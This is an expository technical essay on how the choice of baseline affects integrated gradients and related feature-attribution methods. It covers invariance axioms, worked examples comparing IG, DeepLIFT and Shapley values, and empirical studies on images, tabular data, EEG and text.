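This result is older than the shift experiment. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, studied how to divide a change in some quantity, such as an advertiser's spending, among the variables behind it. One of their axioms is affine scale invariance, which requires that a variable's unit and zero point have no effect on the attributions. They show that the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies it. This is a way of sharing costs, taken from economics, and IG is the same method applied to machine-learning models. Lundstrom and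 colleagues write the axiom as

A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f∘T⁻¹).

Here T multiplies one feature by a nonzero constant and adds another constant, and f∘T⁻¹ is the model adjusted to compensate. The definition of input invariance looks almost the same as that of affine scale invariance, but it leaves out the baseline. Affine scale invariance applies T to the baseline as well as the input, which is why IG always satisfies it.

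*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates the axiom with temperature, which should get the same attribution whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) also lists it among axioms for methods that use a baseline.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, applies the objection to the shift experiment. Tan argues that the comparison between black and zero baselines "lacks fairness" because only the black baseline shifts with the data. When Tan added 0.5 to every pixel and to the zero baseline, the explanation was the same as the original.

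Tan also tried a shift that adds 0.5 only to the pixels in a cross-shaped region. This time, moving the baseline did not restore the explanation, and Tan concludes that every baseline fails under non-uniform shifts. That conclusion contradicts the proof, which holds for any m that the biases can absorb.

Tan's theoretical argument relies on a curve that shows how uncertain the model is about blank images of each brightness. A uniform shift slides this curve sideways, but a cross-shaped shift distorts it, because the image that corresponds to an originally blank one now has a cross on it. That image is no longer on the curve, but it is still a good baseline. The experimental result could come from a faulty bias correction. For example, one bias per filter in a convolutional network can't compensate for a cross-shaped shift.

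### Which baseline rules pass

A baseline rule passes the test for a shift m if applying it to the shifted data and the shifted network gives the old baseline plus m.

| Baseline rule | Same shift for every feature | Different shifts for different features |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | fails | fails |
| Smallest value in the whole dataset | passes | fails |
| Mean or minimum of each feature | passes | passes |
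| Training examples | passes | passes |
| Blurred copy of the input | passes, apart from edge effects | usually fails |
| Nearest point on the decision boundary | passes | passes |

When every value of feature i rises by mᵢ, its mean and minimum rise by mᵢ too. A training example used as a baseline shifts with the rest of the data, so expected gradients, which averages attributions over many such baselines, also passes the test.

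Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If B is the blur, then B(x + m) = B(x) + B(m), so the rule passes only if B(m) = m. This equality holds for a uniform shift, except near the edges if the software pads the image with zeros, but fails for most patterns. Suppose the shift adds a repeating pattern of 0, 0.6, 0, 0.6 along a row of pixels, and the blur averages three neighbouring pixels. The blurred shift is then 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2. The second pixel's baseline should rise by 0.6 but rises by only 0.2, so IG multiplies the pixel's average gradient by a difference that is 0.4 too large.

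Tan proposes another rule, which chooses as the baseline the input on which the model is most uncertain between the labels. This rule passes the test for any shift if there is only one such input and the range of images searched moves with the data. Tan also uses a version that needs less computation because it searches only blank images, but it passes only for uniform shifts.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. A shift moves the whole boundary by m and leaves all distances the same, so the nearest boundary point also moves by m. But the rule can fail if features are rescaled by different amounts. In the worked network, if the boundary is taken to be the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the ReLU switches on, the nearest point to (1, 1) is (0.2, 0.6), and IG gives (1.6, 0.4). If x₁ is then measured in units half as large, its value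 doubles and its weight halves. The network becomes ReLU(z₁ + x₂ − 1), where z₁ = 2x₁, and the input becomes (2, 1). The nearest boundary point is now (1, 0), and IG gives both features an attribution of 1, although only the unit of x₁ has changed.

The test therefore gives a reason to reject some rules, but it can't select one. Any fixed image, such as a black photograph, a white photograph or a drawing of a cat, passes as a baseline if the user stores it as an ordinary photograph and preprocesses it in the same way as the input.

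Rules that pass the test can also disagree about which feature matters most. In the worked network, suppose the mean of the training data is (½, ½) and one training example is (1, 0). IG gives (1, ½) with the mean as the baseline, (0, 1) with the training example, and (1.6, 0.4) with the nearest boundary point, as before. All three baselines move with the inputs under any constant shift, so all three rules pass.

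A method can also pass the shift test and still give poor attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi study a version of SHAP that handles missing features by averaging the model's output over training examples that match the input on the remaining features. This version always satisfies affine scale invariance. They applied it to a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, using a dataset of 442 patients. It gave non-zero attributions to all seven measurements that the model did not use.

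### Zero baselines in practice

The proof shows that users can avoid the problem by moving the baseline, but they may not do so. Tan lists zeros first among the most common baselines for IG, and innsight also defaults to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros for image networks because zero meant black in their data. Many image pipelines now rescale pixel values before passing them to the network. Tan rescales MNIST so that the values run from −0.42 to 2.82, and includes a zero baseline in the comparison. On this scale, zero is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. A user who followed the original advice by entering zeros would get this grey image instead of a black one.

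A baseline of zeros can be meaningless even for unshifted data. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, say that earlier work frequently used zeros as the baseline. They object that no heart produces a signal that is zero throughout, and that cardiologists look for deviations from a normal recording, so they use a recording made at rest instead.

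Despite its title, that paper is about shifts in time, not constant shifts. The resting recording and the recording to be explained may start at different points in the heartbeat, so Getnet and colleagues slide the resting recording along until the beats line up. At each position, they multiply the two recordings point by point and add up the products, then choose the position where this sum has the largest absolute value.

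Adding a constant voltage to both recordings could change which position wins. If each recording covers a whole number of heartbeats, the constant adds the same amount to every sum. Suppose two positions have sums of 3 and −5, so the second wins because its sum is larger in magnitude. If the constant adds 10 to both, the sums become 13 and 5, and the first wins. A baseline that adjusts to shifts in time can therefore still fail the constant-shift test.

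A user might also compare two inputs by computing attributions for each with a zero baseline and subtracting one set from the other. Sun and Sundararajan warn that the result describes a change from the first input to zero and then from zero to the second, and they note that this method violates affine scale invariance.

In the worked network, IG with a zero baseline gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3) at (1, 1) and (1, 0) at (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1/3, 2/3), so x₁ gets a third of the credit for the difference in output even though it is the same in both inputs. Using (1, 0) as the baseline for (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is more sensible because only x₂ differs.

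### Equivalent networks and DeepLIFT

The shift test does not test implementation invariance, which applies to two networks that always give the same output when given the same numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such networks should get the same attributions because training could produce either one, depending on chance factors such as where it starts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that otherwise the attributions may carry information about the network's architecture.

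IG satisfies the axiom because it uses only the function's gradients. DeepLIFT does not, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with these two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the networks agree. If x₁ is less than 1, the argument of the outer ReLU is negative in f and at most zero in g, so both outputs are 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

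Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The DeepLIFT attributions follow from the Rescale rule.

In f, the outer ReLU receives −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Its output rises by 1 while its argument rises by 2, so its multiplier is ½. Both inner ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The attribution to x₁ is 3 · 1 · ½ = 1.5, and the attribution to x₂ is 1 · (−1) · ½ = −0.5.

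In g, the outer ReLU receives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU for x₁ receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Its output rises by 2 while its argument rises by 3, so its multiplier is ⅔. The attribution to x₁ is therefore 3 · ⅔ · 1 = 2, and the attribution to x₂ is −1.

| Network | DeepLIFT | IG |
|---|---|---|
| f | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| g | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

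IG follows the line (3α, α). The output is zero on the first half and the gradient is (1, −1) on the second, so the attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives a different result for g because it averages each ReLU's slope separately and then multiplies the averages.

The disagreement also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), none of the ReLUs has a flat stretch between the baseline and the input, so DeepLIFT and IG each give (2, −1) for both networks.

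Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar problem with Deep SHAP, which computes attributions layer by layer. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the attributions are (¼, ¼, ½). If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are (½, ¼, ¼). Treating the product as a single function gives each feature ⅓.

These examples prove that DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP can fail, but they don't show how often the failure matters. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and IG mostly agreed in their experiments. IG gives equivalent networks identical attributions, so whenever DeepLIFT is close to IG on two equivalent networks, its attributions for the two must also be close to each other.

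A method can also pass the shift test and violate implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does when its baseline is the mean of each feature.

### Rescaling the features

Kindermans and colleagues tested only additive shifts. Multiplying features by constants produces a different list of failures.

If each input feature is multiplied by a constant and the first-layer weights compensate, the raw gradient changes but gradient × input doesn't, as in the earlier example where every input doubled. IG with a zero baseline doesn't change either, since zero times a constant is still zero. With any other baseline, IG stays the same if the user multiplies the baseline by the same constants.

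Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a basketball player's shooting accuracy, which can be a fraction between 0 and 1 or a percentage between 0 and 100. Switching from fractions to percentages makes the gradient 100 times smaller. If someone uses raw gradients to rank accuracy against minutes played, the order can depend on the choice of unit. Gradient × input gives the same ranking with either unit.

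If Kindermans and colleagues had rescaled the digits instead of shifting them, raw gradients would have failed the test and gradient × input would have passed.

### Re-encoding a feature

Input invariance, as Kindermans and colleagues define it, can't sensibly apply to every transformation. Swapping the two inputs of the worked network changes the IG attributions from (4/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 4/3), as it should. Under a literal reading of the definition, this would be a failure. A more reasonable version covers only transformations that act on each feature separately.

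IG can fail this version even if the baseline moves with the data. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which equals (α, α) at position α on the line from the baseline to the input. Its average is (½, ½), so the attributions are also (½, ½).

Now record the first feature as its square, u₁ = x₁², just as one clinic might record the width of a square patch of skin and another its area. The model becomes √u₁ · x₂. The input is still (1, 1) and the baseline is still (0, 0), because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. At position α, the derivative with respect to u₁ is

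x₂ / (2√u₁) = α / (2√α) = √α / 2,

which averages ⅓ over the line. The derivative with respect to x₂ is √u₁ = √α, which averages ⅔. The attributions are now (⅓, ⅔), although the model makes the same predictions and the comparison is between the same two cases.

The change comes from the path, because IG integrates along a straight line in whichever encoding the user has chosen. A straight line in u₁ and x₂ is a curve in x₁ and x₂, since x₁ = √α rises faster than x₂ = α at the start.

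Shapley values with a single baseline avoid this problem. The method switches the features one at a time from their baseline to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For x₁x₂, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Squaring x₁ doesn't affect this, because the method evaluates the model only at combinations of the baseline and input values, and those combinations describe the same cases in both encodings. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof by Sprumont and Wang that no re-encoding changes the Shapley values if it preserves the order of a feature's values.

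Sun and Sundararajan also prove that IG and Shapley values agree for all inputs and baselines only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of functions of single features. A multilinear function is a sum of products, none of which contains the same feature twice. The function x₁x₂ is multilinear, and both methods give (½, ½). Re-encoding x₁ takes the function out of this class, and the two methods then give different attributions.

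The table compares the effects of the three kinds of change. The last column refers to the squaring example.

| Method | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a constant | Squaring x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | same | changed | changed |
| Gradient × input | changed | same | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | same | changed |
| IG, baseline transformed with the data | same | same | changed |
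| Shapley values, baseline transformed with the data | same | same | same |

Shapley values have drawbacks too. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that some of the mixed inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Shapley values also depend on the baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, ½) changes them from (½, ½) to (¾, ¼).

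## How attributions change with the baseline

Changing the baseline can change the attributions, even without shifting or re-encoding the data. In the worked network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), this can reverse the ranking of the two features.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3/2 |
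| (½, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the last four baselines, the ReLU is active all the way from the baseline to the input, so the gradient is always (2, 1). IG multiplies this gradient by the change in each feature. With a baseline of (0, 1), only x₁ changes, so it receives all the attribution, and with (1, 0) the same is true of x₂. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as IG in every row.

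Every row satisfies completeness, but the sum of the attributions varies from 1 to 2, so their sizes can't be compared directly across baselines. The split between inputs can also differ when the sum is the same. Three of the baselines have an output of 0 and a sum of 2, but x₁'s share is half, two thirds or all of it.

### Any attribution is possible in a linear model

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the gradient is the same everywhere. The average gradient for feature i is wᵢ along any line, so

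IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Suppose someone wants the attributions to be a₁, …, a_d. If none of the weights is zero, they can choose the baseline

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ / wᵢ.

For a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, integrated gradients (IG) gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. If every weight is nonzero, any list of numbers aᵢ is the IG attribution for the baseline x′ᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ/wᵢ. These attributions always satisfy completeness, because the output at the baseline changes too, so f(x) − f(x′) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = Σ aᵢ. Only features with a weight of zero have a fixed attribution, which is zero.

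In the investor example (1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 and $1,000 invested), a baseline of zeros gives attributions of $105,000 and $10,000. If the baseline is instead someone who put $90,476 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the two investments look equally important, at about $10,000 each. If that person had put $110,000 into the first investment, its attribution would be −$10,500.

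This is the same algebra that produced the cat, with a baseline of −m instead of a shift by m.

A weaker version of the result holds for ReLU networks, which are linear within small regions of the input space. If the input lies inside such a region, so does any baseline close enough to it, and IG is again the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. These attributions are small, but if no entry of the gradient is zero, the choice of baseline can put them in any proportion to each other. A heatmap that rescales its colours to fit the largest values would hide how small they are.

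Features usually have a valid range, which limits the possible attributions. If a pixel has to be between 0 and 1, and it has a value of 0.3 and a weight of 2, its attribution in a linear model can be anything from −1.4 to 0.6. In the worked network, if both features have to be between 0 and 1, the attribution of x₁ can be anything from 0 to 2 and that of x₂ anything from 0 to 1, as long as the sum is at most 2. Neither attribution can be negative, because the input (1, 1) is at the top of the range.

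The baseline also has to be one that a user would accept. Producing a heatmap of a cat would require a baseline equal to the input minus a distorted picture of a cat, and it's hard to think of a reason to make that comparison. People mostly choose from a short list that includes black images, average images, blurred copies and random noise.

Even commonly used baselines can produce very different attributions. In a linear model, switching from a zero baseline to the mean reverses the sign of the attribution for every feature whose value lies between the two. If black is 0, this affects every pixel that is darker than its average but not completely black. Sarpong and Commey, citing earlier work, say that IG attributions computed with zero and mean baselines can have opposite signs for most features.

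### Features that match the baseline

IG gives a feature at its baseline value an attribution of zero because the feature's distance from the baseline is zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls this distance the delta.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) used IG to explain the predictions of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They call IG blind to the baseline colour. With a black baseline, the attributions for "killer whale" did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Their article also lets readers pick another colour from a photograph as the baseline, and the pixels of that colour then disappear from the heatmap.

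They also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. A good model would predict a very high risk, but IG with a baseline of zeros would give blood sugar an attribution of zero because the patient's value equals the baseline.

A black baseline would be a particularly bad choice for finding floods in radar images. Smooth water reflects the radar signal away from the satellite and looks dark, so the flooded pixels would be close to the baseline. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection, regions that match a constant baseline can get low scores even when they are important.

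The problem also affects features that are only close to their baseline values. The network in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, whose state (x, y, z) circles around one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the centre, where x and y are about zero, a small change can determine which lobe the state enters next, and the gradients are largest. Yet IG with the mean state as the baseline gives x and y little importance there, because both are close to their averages. This is consistent with the large gradients, which measure how much a small change in x or y would alter the forecast.

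Some users choose a baseline that gives certain inputs zero attribution. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies IG to RoBERTa, a language model that represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Some tokens only mark the start or end of a text or fill empty space. The baseline keeps the embeddings of these tokens unchanged, so they get zero attribution and all the attribution goes to the words.

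Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several baselines that avoid a constant colour. A blurred copy of the image removes the preference for one colour over another, but a pixel in the middle of a plain area looks the same after blurring and receives almost no attribution. IG with a blurred baseline therefore favours edges and fine texture. With random noise, some pixels match the baseline by chance, which can leave specks in the heatmap.

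They also describe a maximum-distance baseline, which sets every pixel to the valid value farthest from its actual value. No pixel can match this baseline, since each differs from it by at least half of the range. But a black or white pixel differs by the whole range and a mid-grey one by only half, so if their average gradients are equal, the black or white pixel gets twice the attribution.

### Features far from the baseline

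In a linear model, doubling a feature's distance from the baseline doubles its attribution. A feature can therefore rank first because its value is far from the baseline, even if the model is not very sensitive to it. In the Lorenz system, gradient × input gives z large attributions in the upper part of the lobes, where z is farthest from the zero baseline.

In a network, completeness limits this effect, because the attributions still have to add up to the change in output. But a distant feature can take credit from the others. If the baseline for the worked network moves from (0, 0) to (−9, 0), the output at the baseline is still 0, so the attributions still add up to 2. The ReLU's argument now rises from −19 to 2 along the line, and the ReLU is on for only the last 2/21 of it. The average gradient is therefore (4/21, 2/21). The changes in the features are 10 and 1, which gives

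IG = (40/21, 2/21) ≈ (1.90, 0.10).

With the original baseline, x₁ had two thirds of the credit. It now has 95%, although the model, the input and the total credit are the same. A baseline of −9 would be absurd if x₁ had to be between 0 and 1, but features such as debt or income have no clear range that would rule it out.

### Lines through different parts of the model

In that example, x₂ lost most of its attribution even though its baseline value stayed at 0. Its average gradient fell from 2/3 to 2/21 because the ReLU is now off along most of the line. With a baseline of (½, 0), the ReLU is on along the whole line, and x₂ gets an attribution of 1. A feature's attribution can therefore depend on the baseline values of other features, which cannot happen in a linear model.

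In image networks, the part of the line near the baseline can contribute most to the attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4 as a black image gradually turned into a photograph. The score for the correct label rose quickly and then levelled off, with the large gradients concentrated in the early steps. Most of the attribution therefore came from very dark copies of the photograph, which are probably unlike most of the training images. With a white baseline, the early steps would be very pale copies instead, and the network may respond to those differently.

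Even when the input and the baseline are both realistic, the points between them may not be. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that a straight line between two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

A similar difficulty arises with language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked words, so IG starts from an input that was common in its training. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, and zeros and padding tokens are off-distribution inputs for them, according to the paper. Even with the mask token, the points on the line between baseline and input are mixtures of a mask and a word, which ordinary masking doesn't produce.

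### Measurements on images

These mechanisms show only that the baseline can matter. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 500 ImageNet images. They compared three baselines, which were black images, the average colour of each channel, and blurred copies of the input.

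The paper's score, DiffID, combines two tests of how well the attributions rank the pixels. The deletion test removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records the network's confidence in its original answer. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly and the deletion score is low. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes confidence rise quickly and gives a high insertion score. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the paper's main ImageNet comparison with ResNet18, IG with a black baseline had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097, for a DiffID of 0.159.

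In the separate baseline test, the DiffID scores were:

| Method | Black | Mean | Blurred | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The score for integrated gradients (IG) nearly doubled when a blurred baseline replaced the black one. The best baseline depended on the method. IG did best with the blurred baseline, Guided IG with the mean baseline, and Spectral IG with the black baseline.

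The baseline also affected the comparison between methods. Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues propose, beat IG by 0.189 with a black baseline but only by 0.010 with a blurred one. With a mean baseline, Guided IG came first. The paper's main comparison uses a black baseline for all three methods, so much of Spectral IG's reported advantage over IG may come from IG's poor performance with that baseline.

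Guided IG and Spectral IG replace the straight line with another path. Guided IG changes the pixels with small gradients first. Spectral IG uses the singular value decomposition to split the difference between the baseline and the input into a sum of simple patterns. It adds the strongest patterns first, which tend to be large shapes, and adds fine detail and noise later. The stages overlap, and each pattern takes 40% of the path to appear fully. If every pattern took the whole path, the method would be ordinary IG.

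Kim and colleagues say that IG is more sensitive because its straight-line path puts "all of the burden" on the difference between baseline and input. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A small spread in DiffID also doesn't mean that the attributions stayed the same, because two very different pixel rankings can have the same score. The score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, which is a second choice of baseline. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), this choice strongly affects how insertion and deletion tests rank attribution methods.

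Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image networks with very different architectures, ResNet101 and EVA-02. They used their own variant of IG, which divides the change in output at each step along the line among the pixels, giving more to pixels with larger squared gradients. It doesn't multiply by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still get credit.

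One measure is how well the highlighted region overlaps the object in the image, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Mean of each colour channel | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.052 | 0.164 |

Myana and colleagues found that the constant baselines gave similar scores, and that their results were also close to those for black on most other measures. Noise affected the two networks differently. On EVA-02, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% compared with black, and Gaussian noise reduced it by three quarters. On ResNet101, uniform noise gave the best overlap of any baseline, and Gaussian noise made little difference.

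This result doesn't show that black and white are interchangeable in ordinary IG, where a black baseline hides black objects because of the distance factor that this variant lacks. If anything, the experiment suggests that the distance factor causes much of the difference between constant colours in IG, but Myana and colleagues didn't test ordinary IG with the same baselines to confirm it. The baseline can affect this variant only through the points along the line, so the noise results come from the third mechanism.

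### Measurements on tables, brain signals and text

In an earlier study of tabular data, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) also found that the baseline mattered. They tested IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on five datasets, including spam emails, credit-card fraud and sensor readings of human movement. They replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell. A steep fall meant that the model needed those features.

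No baseline was consistently best. Training examples, constant values, blurred inputs and Gaussian noise around the input often did well, while uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline generally did worse. Haug and colleagues suggest that these last two can produce values unlike anything in the data. They point out that uniform noise did well on images in work by Sturmfels and colleagues, so how well a baseline works may depend on the kind of data.

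Constant baselines may have done well partly because of the preprocessing. Haug and colleagues rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero, so a baseline of zeros would be the average example. On the fraud data, all the baselines did about equally well, but 99.8% of the transactions belonged to one class, and Haug and colleagues advise caution about that result.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found that the baseline had little effect. Their network detects depression from EEG recordings of electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp, or channels, taken from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They used IG to rank the channels by importance with each of two baselines, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed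 rankings. They describe tau as "consistently high" in all five rounds of cross-validation.

One of the baselines was a signal of zeros. Šarčević and Frid describe the other inconsistently, as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data in the methods section, but as subject-specific in the results section. If it was noise, the two baselines were not very different, because they had rescaled every channel to have a mean of zero and the noise would have fluctuated around the zero signal.

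Before ranking the channels, they also took the absolute values of each channel's attributions and averaged them over 400 points in time, then over a person's recordings, and finally over the five rounds. The result is good evidence that the overall ranking of channels was stable. It is much weaker evidence that the explanation for a single two-second recording was stable, because individual attributions could have changed size or sign without affecting the averages much.

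Comparable measurements for language models seem to be scarce. The RoBERTa paper considers filling the word positions with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average embedding, and says that attributions are reliable only if the baseline is appropriate. It also describes Sequential IG, which uses a separate baseline for each word, with only that word masked.

Sequential IG compares the input with a baseline that differs in only one word, so by completeness that word gets the entire change in output. Its attribution is the original output minus the output with the word masked, whatever the gradients along the path. Sequential IG is therefore a slow way to measure the effect of masking each word on its own, and it can miss words that duplicate each other's information.

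The same procedure in the worked network uses (0, 1) as the baseline for x₁ and (1, 0) for x₂. The attributions are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, although the output is 2.

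## Baselines meant to represent absence or neutrality

Since the baseline can decide which feature ranks highest, users need a reason to choose one baseline over another. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2017, they said that the model's score at the baseline should be near zero and that the baseline should contain no signal. Most later proposals develop one of these ideas, defining the baseline either as an input from which the features are absent or as an input on which the model's output is neutral, whatever that input looks like.

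### The two conditions of 2017

A baseline with a near-zero score lets users read the attributions as parts of the prediction and ignore the baseline. But many unsuitable images also score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine an adversarial example, a photograph of a microscope altered almost invisibly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. If this photograph is the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the microscope can show up in the heatmap, because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the two pictures. They therefore also asked for a baseline with no signal at all, so that any features in the attributions come from the input.

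The problem can be worse than the microscope example suggests. A photograph of a microscope scores near zero for "elephant" with almost no alteration. Suppose instead that someone alters the elephant photograph until its score drops from 0.95 to zero, and uses the result as the baseline. No pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, but by completeness the attributions add up to 0.95. Any pixel that wasn't altered gets an attribution of zero, so the heatmap would show the alteration instead of the elephant.

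The near-zero condition rules out less as the number of labels grows. In a network with 1,000 labels whose scores add up to 1, the average score is 0.001, so almost any picture without an elephant will meet the condition for the label "elephant". Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the condition looks reasonable only because of softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into these scores and pushes the scores of unlikely labels towards zero.

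With two labels, no baseline can score near zero for both. A baseline that scores 0.01 for "disease" scores 0.99 for "healthy", so it meets the near-zero condition only when the user is explaining "disease". Sundararajan and colleagues also describe the baseline as an input with a neutral prediction, which is a different condition. A neutral prediction over 1,000 labels gives each a score of 0.001, which is also near zero, but a neutral prediction over two labels gives each 0.5.

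### What it means for a feature to be missing

IG has its roots in game theory, where missingness is easy to define. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, a game has a value for every group of players, and each player is either in the group or out of it. In a network's input image, however, every pixel has to hold some number, and nothing distinguishes a black pixel that stands for "missing" from one in a photograph of a black cat. Ancona and colleagues also noted this ambiguity, according to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*.

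"Missing" can also mean either absent or unknown. A symptom is missing if the patient doesn't have it, but also if nobody has examined the patient. Zero is a sensible way to record that a symptom or word is absent. Blood sugar can't be absent from a living patient, though its value can be unknown.

If a baseline value really means "missing", IG is right to give no credit to a feature that has this value. Sturmfels and colleagues call this central to the definition of a baseline. A black baseline was a problem for the killer whale image because black was part of the animal, and its black parts vanished from the heatmap.

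### Zeros and black images

A blood sugar of zero is a bad stand-in for "unknown" because zero is itself a meaningful value. Using it as the baseline also distorts explanations of predictions for ordinary patients. Suppose a model's risk estimate is 0.9 for a blood sugar of 0, 0.1 for a normal value and 0.4 for a high one, with all other features held fixed. With a baseline of 0, a normal value gets an attribution of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and a high value gets 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so high blood sugar appears to protect the patient. With the normal value as the baseline, high blood sugar gets 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3.

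A black image can fail in the same way. Suppose a network for skin photographs treats dark pigment as evidence of melanoma, and each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, has a weight of −1 in the melanoma score. A black baseline then has the highest possible melanoma score, so a dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 gets an attribution of −1 × (0.2 − 0) = −0.2, which is slight evidence against melanoma. With a white baseline, the same pixel gets −1 × (0.2 − 1) = +0.8.

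The signs in the original IG experiments may have a similar cause. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Attributions were negative inside lesions and positive at their edges, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. But no pixel can be darker than a black baseline, so the sign of an attribution is the sign of the average gradient. If darkness inside a lesion raised the grade, the inside would get negative attributions anyway. Repeating the calculation with a white baseline would have helped tell these explanations apart.

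In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) applied IG to skin lesions with a "Uniform baseline" instead of black. Sturmfels and colleagues use that name for random noise. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with three labels, including melanoma. When the network was trained to resist adversarial examples, the heatmap of a melanoma highlighted areas of varied colour, a common sign of the disease. In some failure cases, it highlighted hairs or dark regions. The experiment varied the training method but not the baseline, so it can't show that noise works better than black. Noise may have its own defect here, because random pixels vary in colour more than any lesion does.

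### Noise, blur and the most distant image

Sundararajan and colleagues accept a pure noise image as an alternative to a black one because it also contains no objects. They prefer black because it may give cleaner visualizations of edges. That reason concerns how the heatmap looks and is irrelevant to which image better represents absence.

Sturmfels and colleagues consider two kinds of noise. Uniform noise draws every pixel at random from the valid range, so nothing of the photograph is left. Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the photograph's pixel values. If those amounts are small, the photograph is still recognisable and very little is missing. If they are large, the photograph disappears, but the result depends on how the software handles values outside the valid range. Redrawing those values gives something close to uniform noise, whereas clipping them to the range turns most values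 into exactly 0 or 1.

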